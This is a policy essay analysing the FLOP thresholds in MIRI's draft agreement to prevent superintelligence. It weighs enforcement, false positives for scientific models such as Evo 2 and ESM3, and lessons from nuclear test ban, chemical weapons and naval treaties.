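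One critic, commenting on MIRI's explanation of its thresholds, argued that negotiators should start from what they can enforce. The critic thinks it may be possible to build superintelligence with 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 can perform in about 27 hours. No inspectors could prevent that, so the critic wants a plan that doesn't depend on preventing it.

MIRI agrees that a higher limit is easier to enforce, since a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than one of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 chips. But it gave ease of enforcement little weight because its priority was to keep the limit below the level where it expects danger. Even a perfectly enforced limit is no use if someone can lawfully train a dangerous model under it.

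The "hardwired pause" proposal starts from enforcement. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed that governments stop the production of chips that can train frontier models. For about ten years, factories would instead make chips that can only run existing models. Inspectors would register and monitor the old chips while owners gradually retired them. Like MIRI, the researchers assume that the United States and China both want to stop but don't trust each other.

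The hardwired pause differs most from the MIRI draft in the violations it is meant to catch. Three of its authors accept in Mint that inspectors may never detect someone training a small model on one computer. They want to stop training runs well beyond the current frontier, which they expect to need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. Fithian told Nautilus that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably took more than 100,000 chips and four to six months to train. A violator would have to use a fleet of that size for training while pretending that it was serving customers.

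A violation on that scale would be hard to hide even from today's monitoring tools. But the plan depends on frontier models continuing to need huge runs, which looks doubtful now that most of the 2026 Claude models have taken less than 10^26 FLOP. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP in about four months. If its operators had methods as good as Anthropic's, they could train something close to a frontier model at a site near the limit of what satellites can find. The paper acknowledges this weakness, saying that the length of the pause depends on how fast training becomes more efficient. It also says that the plan might fail without a sufficiently complete census of existing chips, so even this plan can't rely on spotting large buildings.

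Inspectors would be more likely to notice a violation of a high limit, but they would have less time to stop it. *AI Breakout Time*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that existing models already help researchers build their successors, so each step towards dangerous capability takes less time than the one before. A country that breaks a high limit would therefore start closer to dangerous capability and advance faster. It is hard to say how much less time inspectors would have, because that depends on how strongly AI speeds up AI research, and because a country breaking a low limit could also use the best existing models to speed up its work.

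The critic is right that a ban at 10^20 FLOP would be too extreme, since it would apply to ordinary computers, and the draft effectively allows for this by leaving everything below 10^22 FLOP unrestricted. The 1963 nuclear test ban similarly left out underground explosions, which were hard to detect. At 10^24 FLOP, there is less reason to base the rule on what inspectors can detect. Companies that sell AI openly can't easily hide how they made it, so the limit would bind most of today's leading developers even if inspectors never found a secret site. Secret state projects would remain a risk, but they would also be a risk under a higher limit.

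Negotiators would also have to raise the limit a long way before inspectors could rely mainly on satellites. At 10^25 FLOP, a violator with a year to spare would need about 320 H100s, far too few to spot from above. The site would be large enough to find reliably only at around 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and then only if nobody had concealed it. A smaller increase would mainly make chips easier to count. With a limit of 10^25 FLOP and the same two-year delay, the cluster cap could rise to 160 H100s, which cost about $5 million, and inspectors could ignore the many small clusters below that size.

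## Harmless training and innocent sites caught by each level

Raising the limit would also spare more harmless work, such as a weather service or hospital training a model that needs a lot of compute. A harmless run that the rule bans or burdens is a false positive, even if inspectors judge it correctly. A false alarm occurs when inspectors wrongly suspect an innocent site or a compliant run of a violation. Better inspection can reduce false alarms, but removing a false positive requires a different threshold or an exemption. Negotiators have to weigh both against missed violations, which are prohibited runs that nobody finds.

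### How many models exceed each level

Nobody has a full list of the models above each level. The best source is Epoch AI's database, which *CPSC 573 Final Project* (Malik, 2026) profiled in March 2026. Only 1,379 of the database's 3,237 models had a figure for training compute, and half of those, about 690, were above 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP. A separate file listed 491 large models, for which Epoch AI's cut-off is 10^23 FLOP. The number of known models above 10^22 FLOP is therefore probably between 500 and 700.

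Scher and colleagues estimated that 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) counted about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26 as of April 2025.

| Level (FLOP) | Known models above it | Date of count | New models a year, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 500 to 700 | March 2026 | several hundred |
| 10^23 | 491 | March 2026 | 200 |
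| 10^24 | 50 to 100 | mid-2025 | a few dozen |
| 10^25 | about 30 | April 2025 | 15 |
| 10^26 | 2 | April 2025 | up to 20 |

The yearly figures are rough estimates from thin data, and the 10^24 figure is a guess based on the neighbouring ones. The 10^23 figure comes from Epoch AI's count, which rose from at least 324 models in May 2025 to 491 ten months later. For 10^26, Epoch AI's median projection was about 10 models by the start of 2026 and 30 by the start of 2027. That projection may prove too high, since Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

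All these counts are too low at the lower thresholds. Of the 324 models above 10^23 in May 2025, only 84 were notable enough for Epoch AI's main dataset and had a compute estimate. The shortfall is probably larger at 10^22, and no database lists the trial runs that never become products. Many models could also fall on either side of a limit because their compute estimates are imprecise. Epoch AI considers its "confident" estimates accurate within a factor of 3 and its "speculative" ones within a factor of 30.

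Most of the developers are in the United States and China, the two countries that would hold the vetoes. Of the 81 models above 10^23 in an earlier Epoch AI count, over half came from the United States and a quarter from China.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) believes that even the frontier models of late 2025 did not yet pose the kind of danger the agreement is meant to prevent. On that view, a ban at 10^24 FLOP would have produced 50 to 100 false positives by mid-2025 and stopped no dangerous model. MIRI accepts these false positives in exchange for a safety margin.

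### Scientific and medical models

Some of the models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP are scientific tools, not chatbots. Biohub's *ESM3* describes a 98-billion-parameter protein-design model that took just over 10^24 FLOP to train. Scientists used it to make a fluorescent protein that is only 58% similar to the closest known one. Researchers had already used earlier models in the family to improve antibodies and predict the clinical effects of mutations.

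Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, is a model trained on DNA. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that a classifier built on it had the best results so far in sorting variants of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer. The larger version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6ND formula. The smaller version, with 7 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens, used 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP.

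Other biology models took less compute to train. Evo 1 had 7 billion parameters and trained on 315 billion tokens, according to *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model*. Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes* says that Evo 2 took about 150 times as much compute as AlphaFold, the protein-folding model, which puts AlphaFold near 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* puts the protein model xTrimoPGLM at about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) calculates that RoseTTAFold, another protein-folding model, needed at most 3.7 × 10^20 FLOP.

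Weather researchers usually publish chip time instead of FLOP. *U-Cast* (2026) lists 3,328 H100-days for the main training of FourCastNet 3, 160 chip-days on Google's TPUs for GenCast, and 45 chip-days on old V100s for ArchesWeatherGen. *GraphCast* (2022) reports about four weeks on 32 TPUs. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023) reports three weeks on 256 TPUs for the highest-resolution version of NeuralGCM, which has only 31 million parameters. The table assumes that each TPU sustained between 10^14 and 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s.

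| Model | Field | Training compute (FLOP) | Under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoseTTAFold | Proteins | at most 3.7 × 10^20 | Free |
| ArchesWeatherGen | Weather | below 10^21 | Free |
| GenCast | Weather | 1 to 4 × 10^21 | Free |
| GraphCast | Weather | 0.8 to 2.3 × 10^22 | Close to the monitored threshold |
| Evo 1 | DNA | 1.3 × 10^22 | Monitored |
| AlphaFold | Proteins | about 1.5 × 10^22 | Monitored |
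| NeuralGCM, finest version | Weather and climate | 0.5 to 1.4 × 10^23 | Monitored |
| Evo 2, smaller version | DNA | 1.0 × 10^23 | Monitored |
| FourCastNet 3 | Weather | 1 to 3 × 10^23 | Monitored |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Proteins | 6 × 10^23 | Monitored |
| ESM3 | Proteins | just over 10^24 | Banned without an exemption |
| Evo 2, larger version | DNA | 2.2 × 10^24 | Banned without an exemption |

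People could keep using all of these models, since they predate the agreement. The rule would affect their successors, which are likely to be bigger. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of the largest protein language models has recently grown about 3.7-fold a year. At that rate, it would grow from 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP in about 21 months.

Comparable figures for self-driving cars do not appear to be public. A hypothetical driving model with 5 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens of video and sensor data, would take 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is well inside the monitored band.

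### Hobbyists, universities and start-ups

MIRI's claim that hobbyists will not reach 10^22 FLOP by accident holds up well for people who train at home, because a gaming card with a tenth to a third of an H100's speed would have to run continuously for one to three years to reach that total.

Most small companies also stay below the threshold because they adapt existing models. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens of company documents takes about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly 1/240 of the threshold.

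Universities and start-ups that train their own models, by contrast, can now afford a monitored run on an ordinary research budget. In Malik's profile, the median training cost among the 224 models with a cost estimate was about $27,000. At the November 2026 rental price, that buys about 9,200 H100-hours, enough for 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP at the efficiency DeepSeek achieved and three times as much at full speed. The sample is small and probably leans towards well-known models, but Evo 1 also supports this conclusion. Its training took two weeks on 64 chips and another two on 128, according to *Language Modelling Techniques for Analysing the Impact of Human Genetic Variation*, which is a lot for a university group but well below the scale of a frontier company.

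Raising the monitored threshold to 10^23 FLOP would exempt Evo 1, AlphaFold and probably GraphCast's successors from monitoring. It would also let anyone with a secret training method use ten times as much compute unobserved, so MIRI has a reason to resist the change.

### What approval costs the developer

The first problem is delay, because the draft sets no deadline for inspectors. If the translation company from the earlier example has already reserved its 256 H100s at $2.95 an hour each, it would pay about $18,000 a day whether or not it uses them. A two-week wait would cost about $250,000, at least twice as much as the training, unless the company could postpone the rental or find other work for the chips. A bug found during training could cause another wait if inspectors had not approved that kind of fix in advance.

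Staffing the inspections looks manageable by comparison. If 1,000 runs a year needed approval, and each took two American and two Chinese inspectors one week to inspect, about 90 full-time inspectors could do the work. Finding 90 people who understand training code and whom both governments trust would be harder than paying them.

Disclosure is probably the bigger burden. A hospital group that trains a 2-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of patient records uses 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, so it would have to give the Technical Body's staff access to all the records. Scher and colleagues want logs and supervision to protect health information, trade secrets, bank records and classified data, and they list leaks of sensitive information among the agreement's risks. But a log only records who viewed the data, and the hospital group might also break its own country's privacy law by letting a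 foreign official see the records.

Nobody could read all the data. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 27,000 working years to read a trillion tokens. Inspectors would have to rely on samples and software, and the draft allows reviews through "secure mechanisms". The hospital could run the inspectors' software on its own machines and show them only the results. This would protect patients' privacy much better than supervised reading, but both sides would have to trust the software.

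The list of approved techniques would also hinder science. Evo 2 uses a new model design, which Brixi and colleagues found to be up to three times as fast as a transformer on very long stretches of DNA. Under the draft, inspectors would have had to refuse even the smaller version of Evo 2 until the Technical Body added the design to its list. Scher and colleagues want research restrictions to leave narrow, beneficial models alone, but a design that processes DNA faster may also process text faster.

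The cluster cap is even broader. Scher and colleagues say it covers every supercomputer, so physicists who simulate stars on AI chips would work in a monitored facility even if they never trained a model. They also concede that their definition of AI may be too broad and should not cover obviously safe systems such as spellcheckers.

### Exemptions and how they could become loopholes

The draft addresses false positives by letting the Technical Body exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else its Director-General considers safe. An exemption can permit a run above 10^24 FLOP under supervision, or create a presumption that inspectors will approve a run in the monitored band. The United States and China can each veto an exemption. There is a good case for classing ESM3 and Evo 2 as medical technology, but a large weather model would need the Director-General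 to consider it safe.

Developers can easily claim an exempt purpose. A company could include medical textbooks in a general chatbot's training data and call the model a doctor's assistant. A self-driving car company could argue that its cars need to understand language, signs and human behaviour, and use that to justify training on most of the internet. Safety evaluations are also a difficult case, because the most informative test of a dangerous model requires building one. The draft sets no compute limit on exempt runs, so a single lenient decision could permit a run of 10^26 FLOP.

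Basing exemptions on the training data would be safer. Evo 2 learned only from DNA, and inspectors could confirm that its data contained no English text or computer code. A model like that is very unlikely to learn to plan a takeover or do AI research, however much compute is used to train it. Models also trained on general text or video should have a fixed compute ceiling, perhaps a few times the strict threshold, and inspectors should test them for general abilities after training.

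Training on narrow data can still be dangerous in ways other than superintelligence, the agreement's main concern. Brixi and colleagues left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of Evo 2's training data, and in their tests the model was nearly useless for designing the proteins of human viruses. They warn that further training could give it this ability. An exemption for medicine would therefore need reviewers who know biosecurity.

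Politics could make exemptions too easy or too hard to get. The United States and China could trade approvals, with one exempting the other's models for cars in return for an exemption for its own drug models. Or they could block each other's requests out of suspicion, and the false positives would remain.

### Why most flagged sites would be innocent

False alarms come mainly from the search for hidden chips. Suppose there are 10,000 small data centres, exactly one is breaking the agreement, and inspectors' screening wrongly flags 1% of innocent sites. Even if it always flags the guilty one, inspectors end up with about 100 innocent sites for each real one. The chance that a flagged site is guilty is

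P = d / (d + a × (N − 1))

where N is the number of sites, a is the false-alarm rate and d is the chance of flagging the violator. With N = 10,000, a = 0.01 and d = 1, P is about 1%. The screening is 99% accurate on innocent sites and still wrong about nearly everyone it flags, because violators are so rare.

A second test helps a lot if its errors are unrelated to the first test's. With the same 1% false-positive rate, it would leave about one innocent site alongside the guilty one. But a refrigerated warehouse that looks suspicious in a heat image also draws power steadily, so it may well look suspicious in electricity records too. If the second test cleared only 90% of the innocent sites, ten would remain.

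Inspectors could also demand stronger evidence before flagging a site. Suppose this cut false alarms from 1% to 0.1%, leaving ten innocent sites to visit instead of 100, but lowered the chance of catching a secret project from 90% to 50%. The better standard depends on how burdensome each visit is. Under the draft, the Executive Council must approve each challenge inspection, so a hundred fruitless requests could use up a lot of goodwill. Inspectors could keep a record of the sites they have cleared, which should shorten the list of suspects after the first year.

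Declared runs can cause false alarms as well. If one in a thousand honestly reported computations fails to reproduce exactly, for instance because of a faulty chip, 300 random checks have a 26% chance of at least one failure. Inspectors should repeat a failed check before accusing anyone. They could also wrongly suspect a company of using a forbidden algorithm when its model reaches a lower loss than predicted because its data is unusually good.

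### The errors at three levels

The table treats each level as if a ban began there, and assumes violators have a year to finish a run on H100s at 10^15 FLOP/s each. The false-alarm estimates assume the same 1% rate and use Koopmanschap and Barten's counts of data centres by size. For 10^26 FLOP, where a hidden site would draw about 3 MW, interpolating between those counts gives roughly 1,500 data centres.

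| Level (FLOP) | Known models caught | Hidden H100s needed | Innocent sites flagged | What the rule would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 500 to 700, including most of the larger scientific models | 1 | Too many to estimate | Almost any deliberate violation |
| 10^24 | 50 to 100 in mid-2025, including ESM3 | 32 | At least 100 to 300 | Small hidden clusters |
| 10^26 | 2 in April 2025, up to about 30 by now on Epoch AI's projection | 3,200 | About 15 | Well-concealed sites, and any dangerous run below 10^26 |

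A ban at 10^22 FLOP does badly on every measure except the safety margin. Raising the threshold to 10^24 would exempt about nine in ten of the known models, which is a strong argument for MIRI's choice to inspect training in the monitored band instead of banning it. Raising it to 10^26 would exempt nearly all the rest and make hidden sites far easier to find, but inspectors would then have no right to stop a dangerous model trained lawfully with 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

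### The case that compute catches the wrong models

Some critics think no choice of level can fix these errors. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) argues that a FLOP ceiling relies on a simplified proxy that may not track the risks regulators care about. For example, it cites a training method that let image models keep their accuracy with 68% fewer parameters on average. A rule based on size would treat the larger and smaller versions differently even though they are equally accurate.

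The critics' best example comes from biology. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* notes that RoseTTAFold cost only about $10,000 to train, and concludes that compute controls are impractical for preventing misuse of such tools. Epoch AI raises particular biosecurity concerns about models that predict how transmissible or drug-resistant a virus is. A small model of that kind could fall below every threshold, while the draft would ban a much larger, harmless weather model.

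Heim and Leonie Koessler defend compute as the most suitable measure for picking out general-purpose models that deserve a closer look. The critics' examples don't really contradict this modest claim, because RoseTTAFold is not a general-purpose model. A threshold meant to prevent superintelligence doesn't need to catch a protein-folding tool, and governments can deal with biological misuse through other laws.

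The critics have a stronger case about harmless models above the limit. A FLOP count alone cannot distinguish Evo 2 from a chatbot of the same size, but the training data can. The revoked American executive order combined the two by setting a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 FLOP for biological models, a thousand times lower than its general one, because officials worried about misuse. An agreement against superintelligence could reasonably do the opposite and set a higher limit for models trained only on DNA or weather records.

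## How arms control treaties chose their numerical limits

Governments have put numerical limits in arms treaties for about a century. These limits have often reflected what each side could check and what its own military was willing to give up, and have seldom come from a calculation of what was safe. The closest precedents for a FLOP limit are the nuclear test bans, because they restrict an activity whose size outsiders can only estimate.

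### Three inspections or seven

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests in 1958. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites. By early 1963, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was offering three inspections a year and the United States was asking for seven, according to a 2026 article in the military affairs journal War on the Rocks. Both numbers came from political judgments about how much uncertainty a government could accept and how much spying the inspectors might do, not from technical experts.

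The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures, so settling on five might not have been enough. In August 1963 they signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors. The treaty had no verification measures, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). Intensive testing continued underground.

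An AI agreement could have the same result if governments banned only the training runs they could detect without inspectors, because development would continue below that level. A quota of inspections would also achieve little by itself. If screening flags 100 compliant data centres and one violator, three random inspections have a 3% chance of finding the violator, and seven have a 7% chance. Better screening would help negotiators more than four extra inspections.

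### Why the 1974 limit was 150 kilotons

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield (explosive energy) of the Hiroshima bomb. In March of that year, two officials, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt, advised Secretary of State Henry Kissinger on a threshold treaty in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*. They saw a major attraction in being able to set the threshold to suit both the available means of verification and the amount of testing the United States wanted to continue. They also called such a treaty "essentially a cosmetic agreement with little real significance".

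Negotiators wrote the treaty in about five weeks and left a blank for the number, which President Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev filled in at their Moscow summit. Several levels had support before they met. The table draws on *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), *National Security Decision Memorandum 256* (Kissinger, 1974), the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*, and *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (Timerbaev, 2007), a Soviet negotiator's memoir.

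| Level (kilotons) | Who favoured it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | Director of the US arms control agency | van der Vink and Paine |
| At least 100 | Nixon, in his instructions before the summit | Kissinger |
| 150 | The United States "for now", at a June meeting | State Department |
| 200 | Kissinger and the Soviet foreign minister, provisionally | Timerbaev, second-hand |
| 600 | The American military | Timerbaev, second-hand |

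Accounts differ on how the two sides settled on 150 kilotons. Van der Vink and Paine write that Nixon proposed 100 kilotons in Moscow and that Kissinger raised it to 150 after learning overnight that the defense secretary, James Schlesinger, insisted on it. A former Kissinger aide told Timerbaev that the number had come down from 600 to 200 and then to 150. Records from the time don't fit either account well. The minutes show that the Americans had already settled on 150 before the summit, and that Schlesinger saw little difference between 75 and 150. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from Moscow records that the Americans proposed 150 and Brezhnev accepted it as a big concession.

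Whichever account is right, verification mainly ruled out very high limits and did little to determine the number chosen. Kissinger told the June meeting that 500 kilotons would be "essentially meaningless" when estimates could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 to 2. Van der Vink and Paine say that foreign seismic stations could readily monitor a limit of 75, 100 or 150 kilotons, and that the Americans most likely chose 150 because it disrupted their weapons programme least. Large explosions in Nevada had damaged buildings in Las Vegas, so the United States could no longer conduct them there, whereas the Soviet Union had a remote Arctic site. A limit on large tests therefore restricted the Americans little and removed a possible Soviet advantage.

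The 1974 treaty is therefore a poor precedent for a precautionary limit such as 10^24 FLOP. It looks more like a cap of 10^27 FLOP, which would leave nearly everyone's plans unchanged. At the same meeting, Nixon said of earlier arms agreements, "We agreed not to do things we were not going to do anyway."

The delay before the 150-kiloton limit took effect in 1976 weakened it further. Nixon ordered his weapons builders to finish their essential large tests before then. The Americans tested new warheads at two to seven times the limit and assumed that the Soviets were doing the same. Ifft, the deputy head of the American delegation, counts at least 24 Soviet and 13 American tests above the limit between 1972 and 1976 in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*.

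A rush like that would do more damage to an AI agreement. The MIRI draft lets people keep using models trained before it takes effect, so every company would have a reason to finish the largest training run it could before then. Governments would need an interim limit that applied from the day they announced the deal.

### How an uncertain measurement became an accusation

Seismologists estimated the yield of a test in two steps. They measured the seismic waves at stations around the world, and then converted the result with a formula of this kind:

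M = A + B log q + bias correction

M is the seismic magnitude and q is the yield in kilotons. A and B come from past explosions of known yield, which for the Americans were mostly in Nevada. The bias correction allows for differences in geology. Hot rock under Nevada absorbs much of the energy, while the cold, solid rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it well, so a Soviet test produced larger waves than an American test of the same size. When the United States set off an 80-kiloton device in Alaska in 1965, the formula based on Nevada tests gave 300 kilotons.

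In the 1970s, American experts considered their estimates of a test's yield accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Officials in the Nixon and Ford administrations thought this was good enough. They expected to notice any sustained programme of larger tests, and they saw little military value in a single larger test that went unnoticed.

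In 1977 a scientific panel advising the US Air Force accepted that a bias correction was necessary, but it recommended one only about half as large as the data suggested, to avoid underestimating the size of Soviet tests. As a result, tests near the limit tended to look like violations. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Some outside critics treated the violations as fact, as the Heritage Foundation did in *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984).

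*Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties*, a 1988 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above the 150-kiloton treaty limit, depending on the estimation method. About as many American tests did when analysts used the same method. Even with a perfect correction for bias, about half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons would have estimates above the limit. A country that held ten such tests would have a 99.9% chance of at least one apparent violation.

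Defense officials also overstated how much the margin of error would help a cheater when they told Congress that an estimate of 150 kilotons could conceal a test of 300. A 300-kiloton test has only about a 1 in 40 chance of being estimated at 150 kilotons or less, and the same chance of being estimated above 600. If the errors are random, the chance that five such tests in a row would all be estimated at 150 kilotons or less is about 1 in 100 million.

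Van der Vink directed the congressional study, so it and his later paper with Paine are not independent of each other. But Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, also blamed the accusations on a failure to account for geology, and American officials eventually accepted lower British estimates. Ifft says it is still unknown whether the Soviets ever exceeded the limit. The pattern of tests was consistent with compliance, but scientists could not disprove an accusation about any single test near 150 kilotons.

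The treaty required each side to give the other the true yields of two past tests from each distinct area of its test sites, so that the other could calibrate its formula. But the exchange was due only on ratification, and some senators opposed ratification because they doubted the yield estimates. The two governments did not exchange the data until June 1988. That August, Soviet scientists watched the Americans measure a US test in Nevada with a cable buried near the device, a method the US government preferred to seismology. The cable method gave 155 to 163 kilotons, apparently over the limit, while Soviet seismometers gave 140.

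### What a FLOP limit can borrow from the test ban

Inspectors measuring training compute could easily make the same kind of error. If they had assumed that each of DeepSeek's chips sustained 10^15 FLOP/s while training V3, they would have overestimated the total about threefold, and made a similar mistake on every run with the same hardware. The United States and China could avoid this by letting each other measure a few training runs of known size before any limit applied. They should do this before ratification, rather than delay the data until then as the test ban did.

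Random errors are easier to reduce. If inspectors combine Z independent methods, each accurate to within a factor of K, the combined estimate is accurate to within a factor of

F = K^(1/√Z)

Averaging two estimates with independent errors, each accurate to within a factor of 1.5, would give a result accurate to within a factor of about 1.33. For a FLOP limit, one estimate could come from chip-hours and the other from parameters and training tokens. Averaging would not remove an error that both estimates shared.

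The 1974 negotiators also agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as violations, though either side could ask for an explanation. The Nuclear Museum gives the example of a device expected to yield 145 kilotons that turns out to be more powerful. AI developers need less leeway, because they can stop a run when its FLOP count reaches the limit. Still, under the MIRI draft, any prohibited run counts as an attempt to build superintelligence. That rule is dangerous if one side measures a run at 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP and the other at 9 × 10^23. If the limit is hundreds of times below the dangerous level, the coalition can tolerate an overshoot of 10% or 20%.

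In other ways the test ban was much easier to monitor than a compute limit would be. By 1988, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, foreign seismic stations could detect and identify any explosion above 10 kilotons with high confidence, even if the tester tried to hide it. The treaty's limit was 150 kilotons, so the only dispute was about the size of the explosions. Inspectors could measure a declared training run more accurately than seismologists could measure an explosion, but they might never learn of a secret run, because computation leaves no seismic trace.

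A limit on explosive yield also had a more stable meaning than a limit on training FLOP. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt had considered limiting the seismic magnitude of tests instead, but saw that this would reward anyone who muffled the signal. A magnitude of 4.5 could come from a 5-kiloton explosion in hard rock or a 50-kiloton explosion in soft rock. The governments chose yield, which was closer to what they cared about. A FLOP limit resembles the seismic limit, since developers with better methods can get more capability from the same amount of compute.

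Technology reduced the importance of the 150-kiloton limit, as missiles became more accurate and designers learned to extrapolate from smaller tests. But a 150-kiloton explosion released the same energy in 1990, when the treaty was ratified, as in 1976. If training efficiency tripled every year for those 14 years, a run of 10^24 FLOP at the end would match a run at the start that used almost five million times as much compute.

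### Separate levels for declaring, inspecting and banning

The Soviets had proposed something close to MIRI's two thresholds. Tests below about 5 to 10 kilotons would be unrestricted, tests between that level and an upper limit would be subject to a yearly quota, and larger tests would be banned. The Americans rejected the quota because a country could set off several devices at once. Fred Iklé, who ran the US arms control agency, also feared that the lower level would create pressure to lower the ban to that level. MIRI's version has no quota and puts inspectors on site, but Iklé's worry still applies, because an agreement with a lower threshold of 10^22 would give supporters of a stricter ban an obvious figure to ask for.

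The treaty eventually gained several thresholds through a new protocol, which entered into force with it in December 1990. Each side had to announce all its tests. The other side could send inspectors to any test above 35 kilotons and measure the yield of any test above 50 kilotons from a hole drilled nearby. The limit stayed at 150 kilotons, so close measurement began at a third of it. MIRI's proposed agreement would begin monitoring at a hundredth of its limit, partly because inspectors would also have to look for better algorithms.

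The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 sets different thresholds for different chemicals. Phosgene was used as a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Governments must declare plants that make more than 30 tonnes of it a year, and international inspectors can visit those that make more than 200 tonnes. Sarin, a nerve agent with almost no civilian use, is on a list with much stricter limits. A country may have at most one tonne of all the chemicals on that list combined, and only for research, medicine or protection against chemical weapons.

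Separate FLOP limits for models trained only on DNA or weather records would follow the same logic. The chemical rules are easier to apply, though, because a laboratory can identify sarin from a sample. A developer could later train a DNA model on other data, so inspectors would have to keep track of it.

The test ban negotiators also had a problem with exemptions, because the Soviets used nuclear explosions to dig canals and put out oil-well fires, and nobody could tell these from weapons tests by their effects. Ifft explains that the negotiators counted any explosion at a declared weapons site as a weapons test and any explosion elsewhere as peaceful. A companion treaty held each peaceful explosion to the same 150-kiloton limit as weapons tests, which left little to gain from a false label. The MIRI draft sets no compute limit on exempt training, so it gives developers much more reason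 to mislabel a run.

### Treaties that required scrapping

Some arms treaties have set limits below what countries already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped total battleship tonnage at 525,000 tons each for Britain and the United States, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The signatories scrapped dozens of ships, some still under construction. The START I treaty of 1991 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 strategic nuclear warheads each under its counting rules, when each had more than 10,000. The United States cut up old bombers and left the pieces in the open so that Soviet, and later Russian, satellites could photograph them.

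These treaties show that rivals will sometimes give up weapons they have already paid for, which should encourage supporters of a limit below the AI frontier. The comparison works better for chips, whose destruction inspectors can watch, than for models, which are easy to copy. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would lose its technological lead under MIRI's plan, although American companies would keep their existing models, which are better than their rivals'.

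The naval treaty's limit on cruiser size also became a target. The treaty capped each cruiser at 10,000 tons but not the number of cruisers, and the navies responded by building many of about that size. Some Italian and Japanese ships secretly exceeded the limit, and the treaty had no inspectors. Under the MIRI draft, developers would have a similar reason to train many models just below 10^24 FLOP, or just below 10^22 to avoid inspection.

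START I used simplified counting rules. A bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead, even if it could carry many bombs. This undercounted the weapons, but both sides knew by how much and could check the number of bombers. Negotiators might accept a similarly crude rule for counting the compute behind synthetic data or combined models, as long as it doesn't let developers train a far more capable model under the same limit.

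### When better verification reveals too much

More accurate measurement helped end the dispute over nuclear yields. The War on the Rocks article argues that with AI, better verification could also create disputes. It describes a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China that requires both countries to declare and monitor large training runs, without capping them, so that neither is taken by surprise.

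The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the access that reassures one side also exposes the other. Missile silos are easy to inspect because they have a single purpose. A fermenter is much harder to inspect because it can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it contains many trade secrets. An AI data centre is somewhere between the two, since it is large and visible but the same chips may serve customers, intelligence agencies and the military.

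Inspectors who check a training run's size could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its chips, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. AI makes such inferences easier. Even a series of reports that record only compliance might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a government could store them until it had better software to analyse them. If the inspected country restricts the data to prevent this, opponents at home can use the remaining uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks. The article proposes separating the evidence of compliance from everything else and letting the inspected side verify what inspectors collected and kept, but it concedes that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined state.

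The 1976 treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions is a modest precedent for such a filter. As Timerbaev describes, it let foreign observers attend the largest explosions but barred them from seeing the device or any information about its construction. They needed to know only the yield. An inspector who only has to confirm a FLOP total could work similarly.

The MIRI draft would require much more disclosure, because inspectors would see the code and data behind several hundred models a year at the current rate. The risk of leaking secrets is therefore a reason to set the monitored threshold higher, or to check small runs with software that reports only whether they comply.
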